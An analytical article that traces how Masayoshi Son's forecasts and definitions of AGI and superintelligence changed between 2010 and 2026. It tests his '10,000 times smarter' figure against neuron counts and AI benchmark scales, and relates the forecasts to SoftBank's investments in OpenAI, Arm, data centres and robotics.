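# Masayoshi Son's prediction of superintelligence within ten years

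## What Son said, and how the dates and definitions changed

Masayoshi Son is a Japanese entrepreneur who founded SoftBank in 1981 and still runs its listed holding company, SoftBank Group. The group owns most of the British chip designer Arm, controls the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp. and has a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Son made a fortune on an early stake in the Chinese internet company Alibaba and lost heavily on the office-rental company WeWork. Reuters, in a story carried by CNN (2023), judged that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true but that those about the Internet of Things had not.

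Since 2023 Son has predicted AI 10,000 times more intelligent than people. In June 2024 he expected it in about ten years, and in June 2026 he shortened that to two years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human intelligence. Son has used his own definitions of both terms and has changed them over time, so his dates cannot be compared without checking what he meant each time.

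SoftBank Group publishes Japanese transcripts of its shareholder meetings, and its annual reports carry a letter from Son. Both are better evidence of what he said than the English press coverage, which often omits what the machine would be 10,000 times smarter than.

| Occasion | AGI, or machines overtaking people (year implied) | ASI (year implied) | What Son meant by the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
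| 2010, "Next 30-Year Vision" | Within the vision's span (2040) | – | A "brain computer" that learns and thinks on its own |
| February 2017, Barcelona speech | Within 30 years (2047) | – | Computers that exceed human intelligence |
| 21 June 2023, shareholder meeting | Within 10 years (2033) | Within several decades | At least 10,000 times the sum of all human intelligence |
| 4 October 2023, SoftBank World | Within 10 years (2033) | In 20 years (2043) | AGI: 10 times the sum of all human intelligence. ASI: 10,000 times human intelligence |
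| 21 June 2024, shareholder meeting | In 3 to 5 years (2027–2029) | In about 10 years (2034) | AGI: a human genius. ASI: 10,000 times smarter than any genius |
| February 2025, Tokyo event with OpenAI | "Much earlier" than 2 to 3 years | – | – |
| 27 June 2025, shareholder meeting and letter | – | SoftBank to lead the ASI industry in 10 years (2035) | 10,000 times human intelligence (meeting); surpasses the human brain (letter) |
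| June 2026, CNBC interview | – | Within 2 years (2028) | "Exponentially smarter than all of us" |
| 24 June 2026, shareholder meeting and letter | – | In Son's seventies (2027–2037) | Far beyond human intelligence and "guided by wisdom" |

### Before ChatGPT

The 2010 entry relies on Son's own later interpretation. In *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) recalled that SoftBank's "Next 30-Year Vision" had foreseen computers that would learn and think on their own and connect to robots. SoftBank called this a "brain computer" at the time, and Son now writes that it is precisely what people call ASI. That reading is generous, since a machine can learn and think without being far more intelligent than its makers. In the previous year's letter, SoftBank Group's *Becoming the World’s No. 1 ASI Platform Provider* (2025), he traced his belief in ASI back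 to January 1975. He was 17 and wept at a magazine photograph of a microcomputer chip, but neither this recollection nor the one about 2010 amounts to a forecast that anyone could check.

In his Barcelona speech, Son said that computers running AI programs would exceed human intelligence within three decades, which means by 2047, according to Pressman (2017), *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*.

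### The two forecasts of 2023

By the summer of 2023, Son had shortened his forecast from thirty years to ten. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Son told shareholders that he used its successor, GPT-4, every day. SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023), the Japanese transcript of the meeting, records his forecast in steps. GPT-4 had just passed the American bar examination with a score in the top 10%. Son expected AI to reach the top 1% in every subject in the near future and first place in every subject a few years later. He predicted that people would keep arguing for several years about whether AI could beat the world's greatest genius. Within ten years, he said, machines would all at once overtake humans, until then the most intelligent animals on Earth, in what he called the singularity.

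He then also predicted that AI would end up at least 10,000 times as intelligent as the sum of all human wisdom, using the mathematical term sigma to make clear that he meant a total over everyone alive. He said this would happen "within several decades", and certainly not centuries, by the time the shareholders' children or grandchildren were as old as the shareholders were then. He said he had based this on Arm's plans for future chips.

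The English annual report agrees with the transcript on both dates. In its opening letter, SoftBank Group's *Going on the Offensive to Lead the Information Revolution* (2023), Son placed the singularity within the next decade and the factor of 10,000 "only a few decades away", again measured against the sum of human intelligence. He defined the singularity more exactly in the letter, as the moment when AI surpasses the *collective* intelligence of humans, whereas his words at the meeting could also mean that AI would surpass any single person. These two readings differ enormously, and the ambiguity recurs throughout his later statements.

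On 4 October 2023, at SoftBank World, the group's yearly conference for business customers, Son restated the same outlook in terms of AGI and ASI, predicting AGI within ten years and ASI in twenty. He defined AGI as something ten times as intelligent as all of humanity together, according to a Reuters story carried by CNN. A Japanese account of the speech from Kita City (2024), a ward of Tokyo, gives the same definition in nearly the same words, so the comparison with all of humanity is not a translation error. Reuters reported only that ASI would surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000. For ASI to exceed AGI, that factor must also apply to humanity as a whole.

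Reuters also wrote that Son had never before given a timeline for AGI. This is true only of the term "AGI", because in June he had given shareholders the same ten-year timeline for the singularity. In the speech, he added a multiple of human intelligence that AGI would reach, and gave a firmer date, about 2043, for what had been "several decades" away.

A reader who knew AGI in its usual sense would have misunderstood the speech. Son defined AGI as ten times the combined intelligence of humanity, which almost anyone would call superintelligence. Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023) opened by reporting that superintelligent AI would arrive within a decade. (Son had compared people who resist the technology to goldfish.) Two months later, SoftBank's own *How AGI Differs from Traditional AI* also departed from his definition, describing AGI as human-like,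 general-purpose intelligence and ASI as AI that surpasses human ability at every task. It cites the conference speech but includes neither of Son's multiples.

### June 2024: nearer dates and a different yardstick

Son's forecast became famous through what he said at the shareholder meeting of 21 June 2024. He announced that SoftBank Group's mission was the evolution of humanity through ASI, and that he had been born to bring ASI about, a line that Fortune (2024) and others reported. He asked who in the hall knew what ASI was and estimated that 5% raised a hand. He also said that he had settled on the mission on 11 June 2023, which was ten days before the meeting where he put the factor of 10,000 several decades away.

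According to the transcript of SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), Son now expected AGI in three to five years and ASI in around ten, a large change from his earlier dates. He explained part of the change by saying that his public prediction of AGI within about ten years had been deliberately conservative, out of modesty, and that he had really thought it would come sooner.

Son had also changed his definition of AGI. In October it had meant AI ten times as intelligent as all humanity, and now it meant AI ten times as intelligent as an average person. He first described it as AI that beats humans tenfold in every direction, which sounds like the October definition. He then explained that an ordinary person has an intelligence of one and a genius has an intelligence of ten, so AGI stays within the human range. The English coverage did not convey this change. Verdict accurately reported that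 AGI would be ten times smarter than humans, which fits either definition.

Son also lowered the bar for ASI. He pictured many AGIs linked together like the nerve cells of a brain, forming a system about 10,000 times as intelligent as a human. He told the audience that this meant an intellect 10,000 times smarter than any genius, not the intelligence of 10,000 people. The Japanese version therefore makes clear, as the English does not, that in 2024 he was comparing ASI with one person, though an exceptional one. In June 2023 he had compared it with everyone. He added that he had chosen the figure of 10,000 himself.

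Son's definitions can be compared if intelligence adds up across people, as a sum over humanity requires. With the world population of 8 billion that Son used in 2023, the AGI he described that October equals 80 billion average people. The ASI of June 2024 equals 10,000 geniuses, or 100,000 average people if each genius counts as ten. On this count, the *superintelligence* Son expected in about 2034 is 800,000 times smaller than the *general* intelligence he had expected by 2033. Son would object that being 10,000 times smarter is different from adding up people's intelligence, and he may be right. In that case, the 2023 and 2024 forecasts use scales that cannot be converted into each other, and nobody can say how much sooner the 2024 forecast is.

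Son's letter to shareholders of the same day is less precise than his speech. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) expected AGI "in less than ten years", without repeating the speech's estimate of three to five years, and wrote that it would be only as great as any human genius. He wrote that ASI would be 10,000 times more intelligent "than humans" in one passage and than "human wisdom" in another. Son also used his older definition in passing in the speech, when he said that AGI would overtake the wisdom of all humanity within ten years.

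Son lowered his definition of AGI to human-level intelligence to question why the leading AI companies were all aiming for it. He argued that society could carry on much as before if AI only equaled people, while an intellect 10,000 times greater would overturn every common assumption. The new definition also brought his use of AGI much closer to everyone else's. His change to the definition of ASI is harder to defend, because he kept the number 10,000 and never told shareholders that it now measured something else.

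### From ten years to two

Son repeatedly moved up his prediction for AGI. In June 2024 he said it was three to five years away, and he later shortened this to two to three years. In February 2025, at a Tokyo event where SoftBank and OpenAI announced a joint venture, he said AGI would arrive "much earlier" than that, according to TechYes, which cited The Wall Street Journal.

Son's ASI date did not change over the next year. In June 2025 he wanted SoftBank to become the world's leading "ASI platform provider" within ten years, meaning a company as central to the new industry as Google or Microsoft is to the present one. He also expected a handful of ASI companies to be generating value equal to at least 5% of world GDP by then. His goal for SoftBank did not include an arrival date for ASI, though it fits the earlier forecast of about 2034. Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Vows to Lead ‘Artificial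 Super Intelligence’ Revolution With Aggressive Bets* reports that he repeated the factor of 10,000 at the meeting. In the letter he wrote only that ASI surpasses the human brain.

In June 2026, Son told CNBC that superintelligence was coming "in the next two years". He had been talking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and to engineers there, and had learned that one AI model was designing the next. According to Quartz's report on the interview, Son said his earlier ten-year figure had been intentionally restrained, and "in my mind, I thought it was coming in four years".

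Four years from June 2024 and two years from June 2026 are both June 2028. If Son's account is right, his private estimate did not change between 2024 and 2026, and in the interview he disclosed an opinion he already held. What he learned at OpenAI would then have confirmed the estimate without bringing it forward.

The 2024 transcript makes that account hard to accept. Son said he believed the ten-year figure for ASI from the bottom of his heart (*shinsoko*), minutes after admitting that his public date for AGI had been too conservative. That would have been the natural moment to admit the same about ASI. A private date of 2028 would also have put ASI inside the 2027 to 2029 window he was giving for AGI, although ASI was supposed to grow out of a network of AGIs. He may still have privately expected ASI sooner, but nothing in his letters of 2024 and 2025 supports the four-year estimate,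 and this was the second time he had described an overtaken forecast as deliberately understated.

### What Son told shareholders in 2026

At the shareholder meeting of 24 June 2026, Son spoke about ASI at length but was much vaguer about the date. He was 68 and had long planned to hand over the company in his sixties, but The Next Web (2026) reported that he asked for another 10 or 15 years. According to a Jiji Press dispatch, Adnkronos' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026), he aims to achieve ASI in his seventies. The passages quoted from the English transcript in Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son* are no more precise. In them he says he would like to "pursue" ASI in his seventies and that "ASI will be coming". Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) puts ASI "in the next decade", which may only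 paraphrase the same remark.

Son's statements in the interview and at the meeting are, strictly speaking, compatible. He turns 70 in August 2027, so ASI in mid-2028 would arrive in his seventies. But his seventies run to 2037, and it is not obvious why someone who expects superintelligence in two years would need fifteen more to pursue it. He came closest to the CNBC timetable when asked about Elon Musk's plan for data centres in orbit. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the next few years of the AI contest would matter far more than anything a decade or so away.

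The letter he signed that day gives no date for ASI beyond the phrase about his seventies, and it omits the factor of 10,000. Son wrote that ASI must be intelligence "guided by wisdom", in harmony with human reason and morality, and not just superior cognitive ability. In 2025 he had said superintelligence also needed compassion and kindness, but by 2026 he had made such qualities part of the definition. This makes the forecast harder to test, because a machine could be vastly more capable than any person and still not count as ASI if it was judged unwise. Legal caution does not explain the missing numbers very well, because Son gave both dates and multiples at the 2023 and 2024 meetings, whose transcripts open with pages of disclaimers about forward-looking statements.

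Three weeks later, on 14 July 2026, Son estimated that AI-related industries would account for about 20% of world GDP in 2040, which he called "the world of superintelligence" (Ono, 2026, *‘Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward’*). The year before, he had spoken of at least 5% by 2035, counting only the few companies that would lead in ASI. The 2040 figure describes an economy in which superintelligence is already at work, so it is consistent with an arrival in 2028 or several years later.

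## Where the factor of 10,000 comes from, and whether the reasoning holds

Son explained the factor of 10,000 in full at SoftBank World in October 2023, in a speech recorded in Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024). He showed the audience a picture of a goldfish and asked whether it could ever learn the word "abc". Intelligence, he said, depends on hardware and software. In an animal, the hardware is the number of neurons and the software is learning. In AI, the hardware is the chips, and the rest comes from training and from inference, which means running a trained model on new questions. A goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. Son said ASI would be 10,000 times as intelligent as humanity, so within 20 years the gap between AI and people would be as wide as the gap between people and goldfish today. He added that a factor of ten would be like the gap between people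 and monkeys.

The argument has gaps even if the neuron count is right. Son calls learning half of intelligence but leaves it out of the ratio. He compares one person with one goldfish, yet in the same speech he compared ASI with everyone alive, so the goldfish comparison fits his later definition of ASI (10,000 times one person) better than the one he was explaining. More seriously, the comparison illustrates how large a factor of 10,000 is but gives no reason to expect AI to reach it. He would need a hardware forecast for that, and in June 2023 he had told shareholders only that he was drawing on Arm's plans for future chips.

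The press took the goldfish as an insult. Fortune quoted Son asking "Do you want to be a goldfish?", and Business Insider ran the headline *Softbank chief says that those who don't adopt AI are 'goldfish'* (2023). Son did use it that way at the end of the speech, when he asked Japan whether it would use AI or become a goldfish left behind by the times. In Seoul in December 2025, he used the fish purely as a measure. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* reports that he told South Korea's president that a human brain and a goldfish's differ by 10,000 times, and that with ASI "we will become fish". The insult and the measurement do not fit together well, because if ASI will exceed everyone by 10,000 times, people who adopt AI become goldfish too.

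### The neuron counts

If a human brain has 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate, a goldfish would need about 8.6 million to match Son's ratio. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the human estimate to the brains of four men and noted that a later study of five elderly women found an average of 67 billion. Goriely's range for the average is 61 to 99 billion, a small uncertainty compared with that in the goldfish's neuron count.

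Estienne, Simion and colleagues (2024), in *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, counted the brain cells of eleven fish species, though not the goldfish. They counted all cells, not only neurons, so their figures should be compared with the total number of cells in a human brain. That total is about 170 billion, made up of 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells (*The uniqueness of the human brain*). A zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish, had 8.9 million brain cells, so a human has about 19,000 times as many. A trout had 101 million, so a human has about 1,700 times as many.

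A grown goldfish is much closer in size to the trout. The goldfish in *Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle* weighed 80 to 120 grams, more than a hundred times as much as a zebrafish. Interpolating by body weight between the zebrafish and the trout gives about 80 million cells for a 100-gram goldfish, which makes the ratio about 2,000. This estimate is crude because fish of similar weight can have quite different cell counts. Tool-using wrasses averaging 92 grams had 185 million cells, and the ratio would fall to about 900 if a goldfish had that many. Son's figure is about right for a very small fish and probably several times too high for a full-grown goldfish.

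### Whether neurons measure intelligence

Intelligence does not rise in proportion to the number of neurons in the brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human number. Yet elephants do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognizing themselves in a mirror, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*. The elephant has 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and only 5.6 billion in the cerebral cortex, about a third of the human number. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think intelligence is related to the number of neurons in the cortex rather than the total for the whole brain.

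It is unclear whether whales fit that view, because researchers disagree about how many neurons they have in their cortex. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) estimated from tissue samples that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons in its neocortex than any other mammal studied, including humans. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reported 3.2 billion neurons in a minke whale's cortex, where an earlier estimate from samples had given 12.8 billion. The researchers broke down half of the brain into a liquid suspension, counted the cell nuclei and doubled the result. They concluded that the older method had grossly overestimated the number of neurons in whales. They examined only one animal, but if they are right, whales no longer contradict the cortical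 rule.

Birds have no layered cortex. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens an adapted version of a test battery for primates, with tasks on quantities, causes and the experimenter's intentions. At four months old, the ravens already performed much like adult chimpanzees and orangutans. Densely packed neurons explain part of this. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, according to *Bird brains*, which is a good reason to count neurons instead of weighing brains. But a raven's brain is so much smaller than an ape's that even twice the density leaves it with far fewer neurons.

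There is also no agreed way to measure how many times more intelligent people are than goldfish. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes that no test of general ability, comparable to IQ in humans, works across species. In the experiments of *GoFish*, goldfish learned to choose the side of the tank that brought food, and did so 88% of the time. After the researchers switched the sides, the fish relearned the task and reached 79%. Nobody can use such results to work out whether people are 100, 10,000 or a million times as intelligent.

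If Son's ratio is right, 10,000 goldfish together have as many neurons as one person, but they still cannot read "abc". Intelligence also depends on how the neurons are connected and what they have learned, and the same is true of chips.

### Two routes from AGI to ASI

Son has offered two explanations of how AI would go from human level to 10,000 times beyond it. The first is his network of AGIs from 2024. In that year's letter, Son added that the AGIs would stimulate each other and so evolve faster. (PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son*, citing CNBC, has the interacting models already being ASI, which would make the explanation circular.)

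The network must do more than pool the intelligence of its members. A thousand AGIs, each equal to ten ordinary people, would add up to 10,000 people, and Son meant more than that. Nerve cells achieve together what none of them can do alone. Groups of people give the idea some support, since a laboratory or a company can do things no member could do alone. But some 8 billion people already exchange ideas, and few would describe the result as a mind 10,000 times smarter than its cleverest member. The analogy with neurons does not show whether the gain from connecting AGIs would be large or small.

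His second explanation, from June 2026, is that AI models will design their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Quartz, he reasons that human engineers will eventually be unable to keep pace and that the models will become exponentially smarter than people. Unlike the network explanation, this one gives a reason for progress to speed up, since a better model is also better at designing models.

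Whether the growth is exponential depends on how much each generation adds. If capability could be measured in units and every model were twice as capable as the one before, AI would pass a factor of 10,000 in the fourteenth generation. If the first successor were instead 100% better, the next 50%, the next 25%, and so on, every model would still improve on its designer, but the total gain would never reach fivefold. Son assumes something like the first pattern. AI already speeds up AI research, but a speed-up over a few generations is compatible with either pattern.

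### How fast intelligence would have to grow

The table shows the steady growth that each of Son's dates requires, starting from an AI equal to one person.

| Forecast | Total rise | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years (October 2023) | 10,000-fold | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| 10 years (June 2024) | 10,000-fold | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 2 years (June 2026) | 10,000-fold | 100-fold | 55 days |
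| 20 years, measured against all humanity | 80-trillion-fold | 5-fold | 5 months |

The 20-year rate matches the popular version of Moore's law, in which chips double in power every 18 months. That fits Son's remark about Arm's plans, and it means his 2023 forecast required intelligence to grow only as fast as the industry was used to seeing chips improve. The two-year rate requires a hundredfold improvement each year, which chips have never achieved. But Son gave no multiple in the 2026 interview, so the two-year row assumes he still had 10,000 in mind.

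The last row uses the 2023 definition. If intelligence adds up across people, that target is 8 billion times higher than 10,000 times one person's intelligence and takes another 33 doublings to reach.

Son did not expect steady growth. AI News (2024) reports that he predicted AI would reach one to ten times human intelligence by 2030 and 10,000 times by 2035. Its intelligence would therefore have to grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold in those five years, or about four- to sixfold a year.

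### What "10,000 times smarter" could measure

All these rates need a quantity that can double, but intelligence has no agreed unit. IQ isn't one, because an IQ score is a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. A score of 140 means that fewer than 1% of people score higher, not that the person is 1.4 times as intelligent as average. The top person among 8 billion would score about 195, and nobody would rank above that. Son's 2024 scale, on which a genius scores ten, does not correspond to any IQ test.

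Tests of AI have the same problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 standard tests into one scale. It predicts a model's score on a test as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Only the difference between C and D matters, so adding 100 to every C and D changes no prediction. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a ratio of about 1.7, but adding 100 to both makes the ratio about 1.01. The scale therefore puts GPT-5 1.05 points ahead of GPT-4 but can't show that it is any particular number of times smarter.

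Computing power does have a true zero and can grow 10,000-fold. But in the model that Ho and colleagues fitted, capability rises only with the logarithm of the computing power used in training: C = k log F + b, where F is the number of operations, b reflects the quality of the algorithms and k averages 0.168. With the same algorithms, 10,000 times the computing power adds about 1.5 points. That is one and a half times the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, a large improvement but much smaller than the gap between a goldfish and a person.

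Speed is just as easy to measure. An AI that thought like a person but 10,000 times faster would get through a year of thinking in 53 minutes. It could be enormously useful, but a person with enough time could have had the same ideas, because speeding up a mind doesn't give it new abilities. Son leaned towards this measure in his 2025 letter, SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, where he wrote that processing power and computational speed "may translate into raw intelligence".

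A third candidate is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining 0.55 points a year, which by their conversion makes tasks 7.6 times longer each year. At that pace, AI would go from one-hour tasks to 10,000-hour tasks, about five years of full-time work, in roughly four and a half years. That makes Son's ten-year forecast look almost cautious, though two years would still be much too short. The measure also depends on how long a person takes to do each task, so it cannot cover work that no person could do, which is central to Son's idea of ASI.

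Ho and colleagues also estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. This rate is well above the 2.5-fold a year of Son's ten-year forecast, but it doesn't confirm the forecast because it measures a reduction in the computing power needed rather than growth in capability. With computing power held fixed, it adds only about 0.3 points of capability a year. Ten years of sixfold reductions would compound to a factor of 60 million but add three points, less than three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

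Measuring progress in points may understate it, since a gain of one point also corresponds to handling tasks about 40 times longer. The same improvement looks steady in points but very rapid in task length, and neither scale is clearly a better measure of intelligence. A single number also hides differences between models, some of which are strong at programming but weak at interpreting images.

### The number as an image

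Son chose the figure of 10,000 himself, and he could answer most of these objections by treating it as an illustration. It is a reasonable one, because the neuron ratio is right to within a factor of about ten and the comparison with a goldfish conveys something that a benchmark cannot. A goldfish thinks more slowly than its owner, but it also has no idea what reading is, and no explanation would help. An AI that far beyond people might have thoughts that they could not follow even in outline, and the neuron counts don't rule this out.

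On this reading, however, the number cannot be tied to a date, because nobody could tell whether AI had reached 10,000 or only 1,000. AI might also surpass people in the way Son describes long before anything about it had grown 10,000-fold. The human cortex has only about twice as many neurons as that of a gorilla or an orangutan, as Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues note, yet gorillas do not follow human conversation.

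## What SoftBank did with its money

SoftBank's investments give some indication of how seriously Son takes his forecast. In March 2023 the group held more than ¥5 trillion in cash and other liquid funds. Its loan-to-value ratio, net debt divided by the value of its shareholdings, was 11%. SoftBank's policy is to keep the ratio below 25% in normal times and below 35% in a crisis. The group had sharply cut new investments after technology shares collapsed in 2022, and in June 2023 Son told shareholders that it would go back on the offensive.

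SoftBank's spending started slowly, and most of its big commitments came in 2025 and 2026. SoftBank Group's *Q1 FY2026 Earnings Results* (2026) charts its loan-to-value ratio (LTV) since 2021. The ratio was lowest in June 2024, at 7.8%, the same month Son forecast ASI in about ten years. It was low partly because Arm had listed its shares the previous September and they had then risen in value, which lowers the ratio even if SoftBank repays nothing. SoftBank had also made few large purchases by then.

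| Date | What SoftBank backed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software | Led a $1.05 billion funding round |
| July 2024 | Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips | Price undisclosed |
| By March 2025 | OpenAI, first investment | $2.2 billion |
| January 2025 | Stargate, a plan for US data centres with OpenAI and others | $500 billion over four years, from all partners |
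| March 2025 | Ampere, an American chip designer | $6.5 billion |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second commitment | Up to $30 billion |
| October 2025 | The robotics business of ABB, a Swiss-Swedish engineering group | $5.4 billion |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, third commitment | $30 billion |
| March 2026 | Power plants and a data centre in Ohio | 10 gigawatts of each |
| May 2026 | Data centres in France | 5 gigawatts |
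| September 2026 | DigitalBridge, an investor in data centres (deal completed) | $3.1 billion |

In the year to March 2026, SoftBank invested $44.0 billion (SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review*), about three quarters of it in OpenAI. Its April 2025 commitment to OpenAI would have shrunk to $10 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its for-profit arm by the end of the year or, in some circumstances, early 2026. OpenAI did reorganise it in time, and by March 2026 SoftBank had put in $34.6 billion, slightly more than the $32.2 billion it had planned. It paid another $30 billion in three equal instalments, the last on 1 October 2026. That brought the total to $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of SoftBank's latest accounts, *ソフトバンクG、4〜9月期は純損失7680億円 米国の発電設備の見直しで5972億円の損失* (2026).

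### The four corners

In his 2026 letter, Son described these purchases as parts of one plan. He wrote that ASI needs AI models, chips to run them, data centres with enough electricity, and robots through which AI can act in the physical world. He compared the four to the corners of the board in Othello. Players of the game capture pieces by trapping them between their own, but a piece in a corner can't be trapped, so a player who holds all four corners usually wins even when behind on the rest of the board.

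SoftBank's position in these areas is much less secure. It is strongest in chips, because it controls Arm. Son argues that AI agents will also raise demand for general-purpose processors, Arm's speciality, after a first phase in which graphics processors did most of the computing. In AI models, SoftBank has a minority stake in one of several strong competitors. China blocked its largest robotics purchase, the ABB deal, in early November 2026, as AFP reported in Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026).

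SoftBank has already recorded a $3.7 billion loss on infrastructure, including $2.85 billion in deposits it could not recover. By the end of September 2026, a subsidiary had paid about $9.5 billion for equipment to generate power for American data centres and for capacity at the factories that make the equipment. It then changed its purchasing plans because its projects' requirements had changed. SoftBank told investors that none of this concerned the Ohio site, and it obtained the right to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on equipment over the next ten years, as 日本時事新聞 reports.

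Someone who thinks superintelligence is near would have reason to value speed over price and pay for generators before settling what the projects need. So would a developer who expects generators to be scarce. The loss is therefore a plausible result of Son's timetable, but it doesn't prove that the timetable drove the decision.

### Which purchases the forecast explains

SoftBank made some of its most important AI investments before Son's forecast. It bought Arm in 2016 and opened the first Vision Fund, its vehicle for large stakes in technology companies, in 2017, according to the timeline in SoftBank Group's *「情報革命」に投資し、NAVの最大化を目指す*. At the time, Arm designed chips mainly for mobile phones. Son already believed in 2017 that computers would overtake people within thirty years, but that timescale gave him little reason to hurry. In 2025 he gave Arm, which SoftBank had owned for nine years,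 a new purpose when he described it as one of two "essential engines" of the ASI plan.

SoftBank's interest in robots has also come and gone, for reasons that have little to do with the date of superintelligence. It bought the American robot maker Boston Dynamics from Google's parent company and sold most of it to Hyundai in 2021. Two years later Son was predicting machines 10,000 times as intelligent as humanity, and by 2026 he counted robots among the four things essential to ASI.

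SoftBank's concentration on OpenAI, by contrast, came after the forecast, and Son explained it in those terms. In the 2025 letter, published by SoftBank Group, he wrote that he was "going all in" on ASI and expected OpenAI to become the most valuable company in the world. In October 2025 SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, for $5.83 billion, and planned to put some of the money into OpenAI (Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025)). Son was betting on OpenAI to reach ASI first, as well as on ASI itself. A belief in ASI alone would have been a reason to keep the Nvidia stake, since Nvidia would presumably sell many of the chips.

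Son's record at picking AI companies is mixed. By June 2026 the second Vision Fund, which holds the OpenAI stake, had invested $109.8 billion and had a net gain of $21.3 billion. The OpenAI stake had gained about $45 billion, so the fund's other investments together had lost more than $20 billion.

Alex Clavel, who runs the company that manages the Vision Funds, told Reuters that SoftBank had borrowed largely because it did not want to sell assets that it expected to keep rising (Reuters' *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026)). That choice is probably the best evidence in the accounts that SoftBank's management believes what Son says about AI, since the borrowing is expensive and the company could have avoided some of it. Even so, SoftBank has kept its 25% limit on LTV, so it is less "all in" on borrowing than on what it buys.

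SoftBank's investments could also succeed with AI far short of superintelligence. Dan Baker, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told Reuters that share prices already reflect an expectation that AI will take over a large part of people's mental work. If that happens, he said, it is hard to see SoftBank's investments failing. An investor could therefore make every purchase in the table while believing that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as humans was centuries away.

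### Son's sums

Son expects a few ASI companies to generate 5% of world GDP by 2035, or around ¥1,300 trillion a year. In the 2025 letter, he added that their profit margins might approach 50%, because the largest technology companies become more profitable as they grow.

For ¥1,300 trillion to be 5% of world GDP, world GDP must reach ¥26,000 trillion, or about $180 trillion at the letter's exchange rate. It was about $110 trillion in 2024, so Son was assuming growth of roughly 5% a year, including inflation, which is close to the average of the past thirty years. His estimate implies that ASI will make up a large share of the world economy but hardly affect its growth rate. This is odd, because he expects ASI to overturn every common assumption.

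If the ¥1,300 trillion is sales, a 50% margin would mean a yearly profit of ¥650 trillion, or about $4.5 trillion. Suppose OpenAI earned a quarter of this, investors valued it at 20 times its profit, and SoftBank still owned 13%. The stake would be worth about ¥420 trillion, against a cost of roughly ¥10 trillion. Even if the total profit were only a tenth as large, SoftBank would have quadrupled its money. But the calculation assumes that OpenAI is one of the winners and that competition does not push margins down.

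Son's second figure is a target for SoftBank's net asset value (NAV), the value of its shareholdings minus its net debt. In June 2026 he set the target at ¥1 quadrillion (¥1,000 trillion) for 2042. NAV was then ¥74 trillion, so it would have to grow 13.5-fold in 16 years, or about 18% a year. He pointed out that SoftBank had grown faster before, 15-fold between 1994 and 2010 and 25-fold between 2010 and 2026.

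Those multiples correspond to growth of about 18% and 22% a year, so the target does not look extravagant beside them, though the comparison depends heavily on the dates chosen. The 1994 figure is SoftBank's market value, because Son's chart has no NAV before 1999. The 2026 figure comes from a week when Arm's shares were exceptionally high. NAV was only ¥40.1 trillion at the end of March, and measuring to that date lowers the second period's growth from 22% to less than 18% a year. By the end of September 2026, NAV had fallen back to ¥59.8 trillion, and reaching the target from there requires growth of about 19% a year.

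Son's target for 2042 also fits poorly with superintelligence in 2028. If SoftBank were at the centre of the most valuable industry in history, it might expect to grow much faster than it did by selling broadband and owning part of Alibaba. The target would be an ambitious but normal one for a successful technology investor in a world without superintelligence.

### How investors responded

SoftBank's shares fell after Son's speech in June 2024, but one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought of a ten-year forecast. The gap between SoftBank's net asset value (NAV) and its market value looks more informative. In June 2026 the stock market valued SoftBank at ¥37 trillion, half its NAV. A week later its stake in Arm was worth about ¥39 trillion after subtracting the loans secured on it and all of SoftBank's other net debt. Investors who bought SoftBank at that valuation and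 accepted Arm's share price were therefore paying nothing for the OpenAI stake and SoftBank's other assets.

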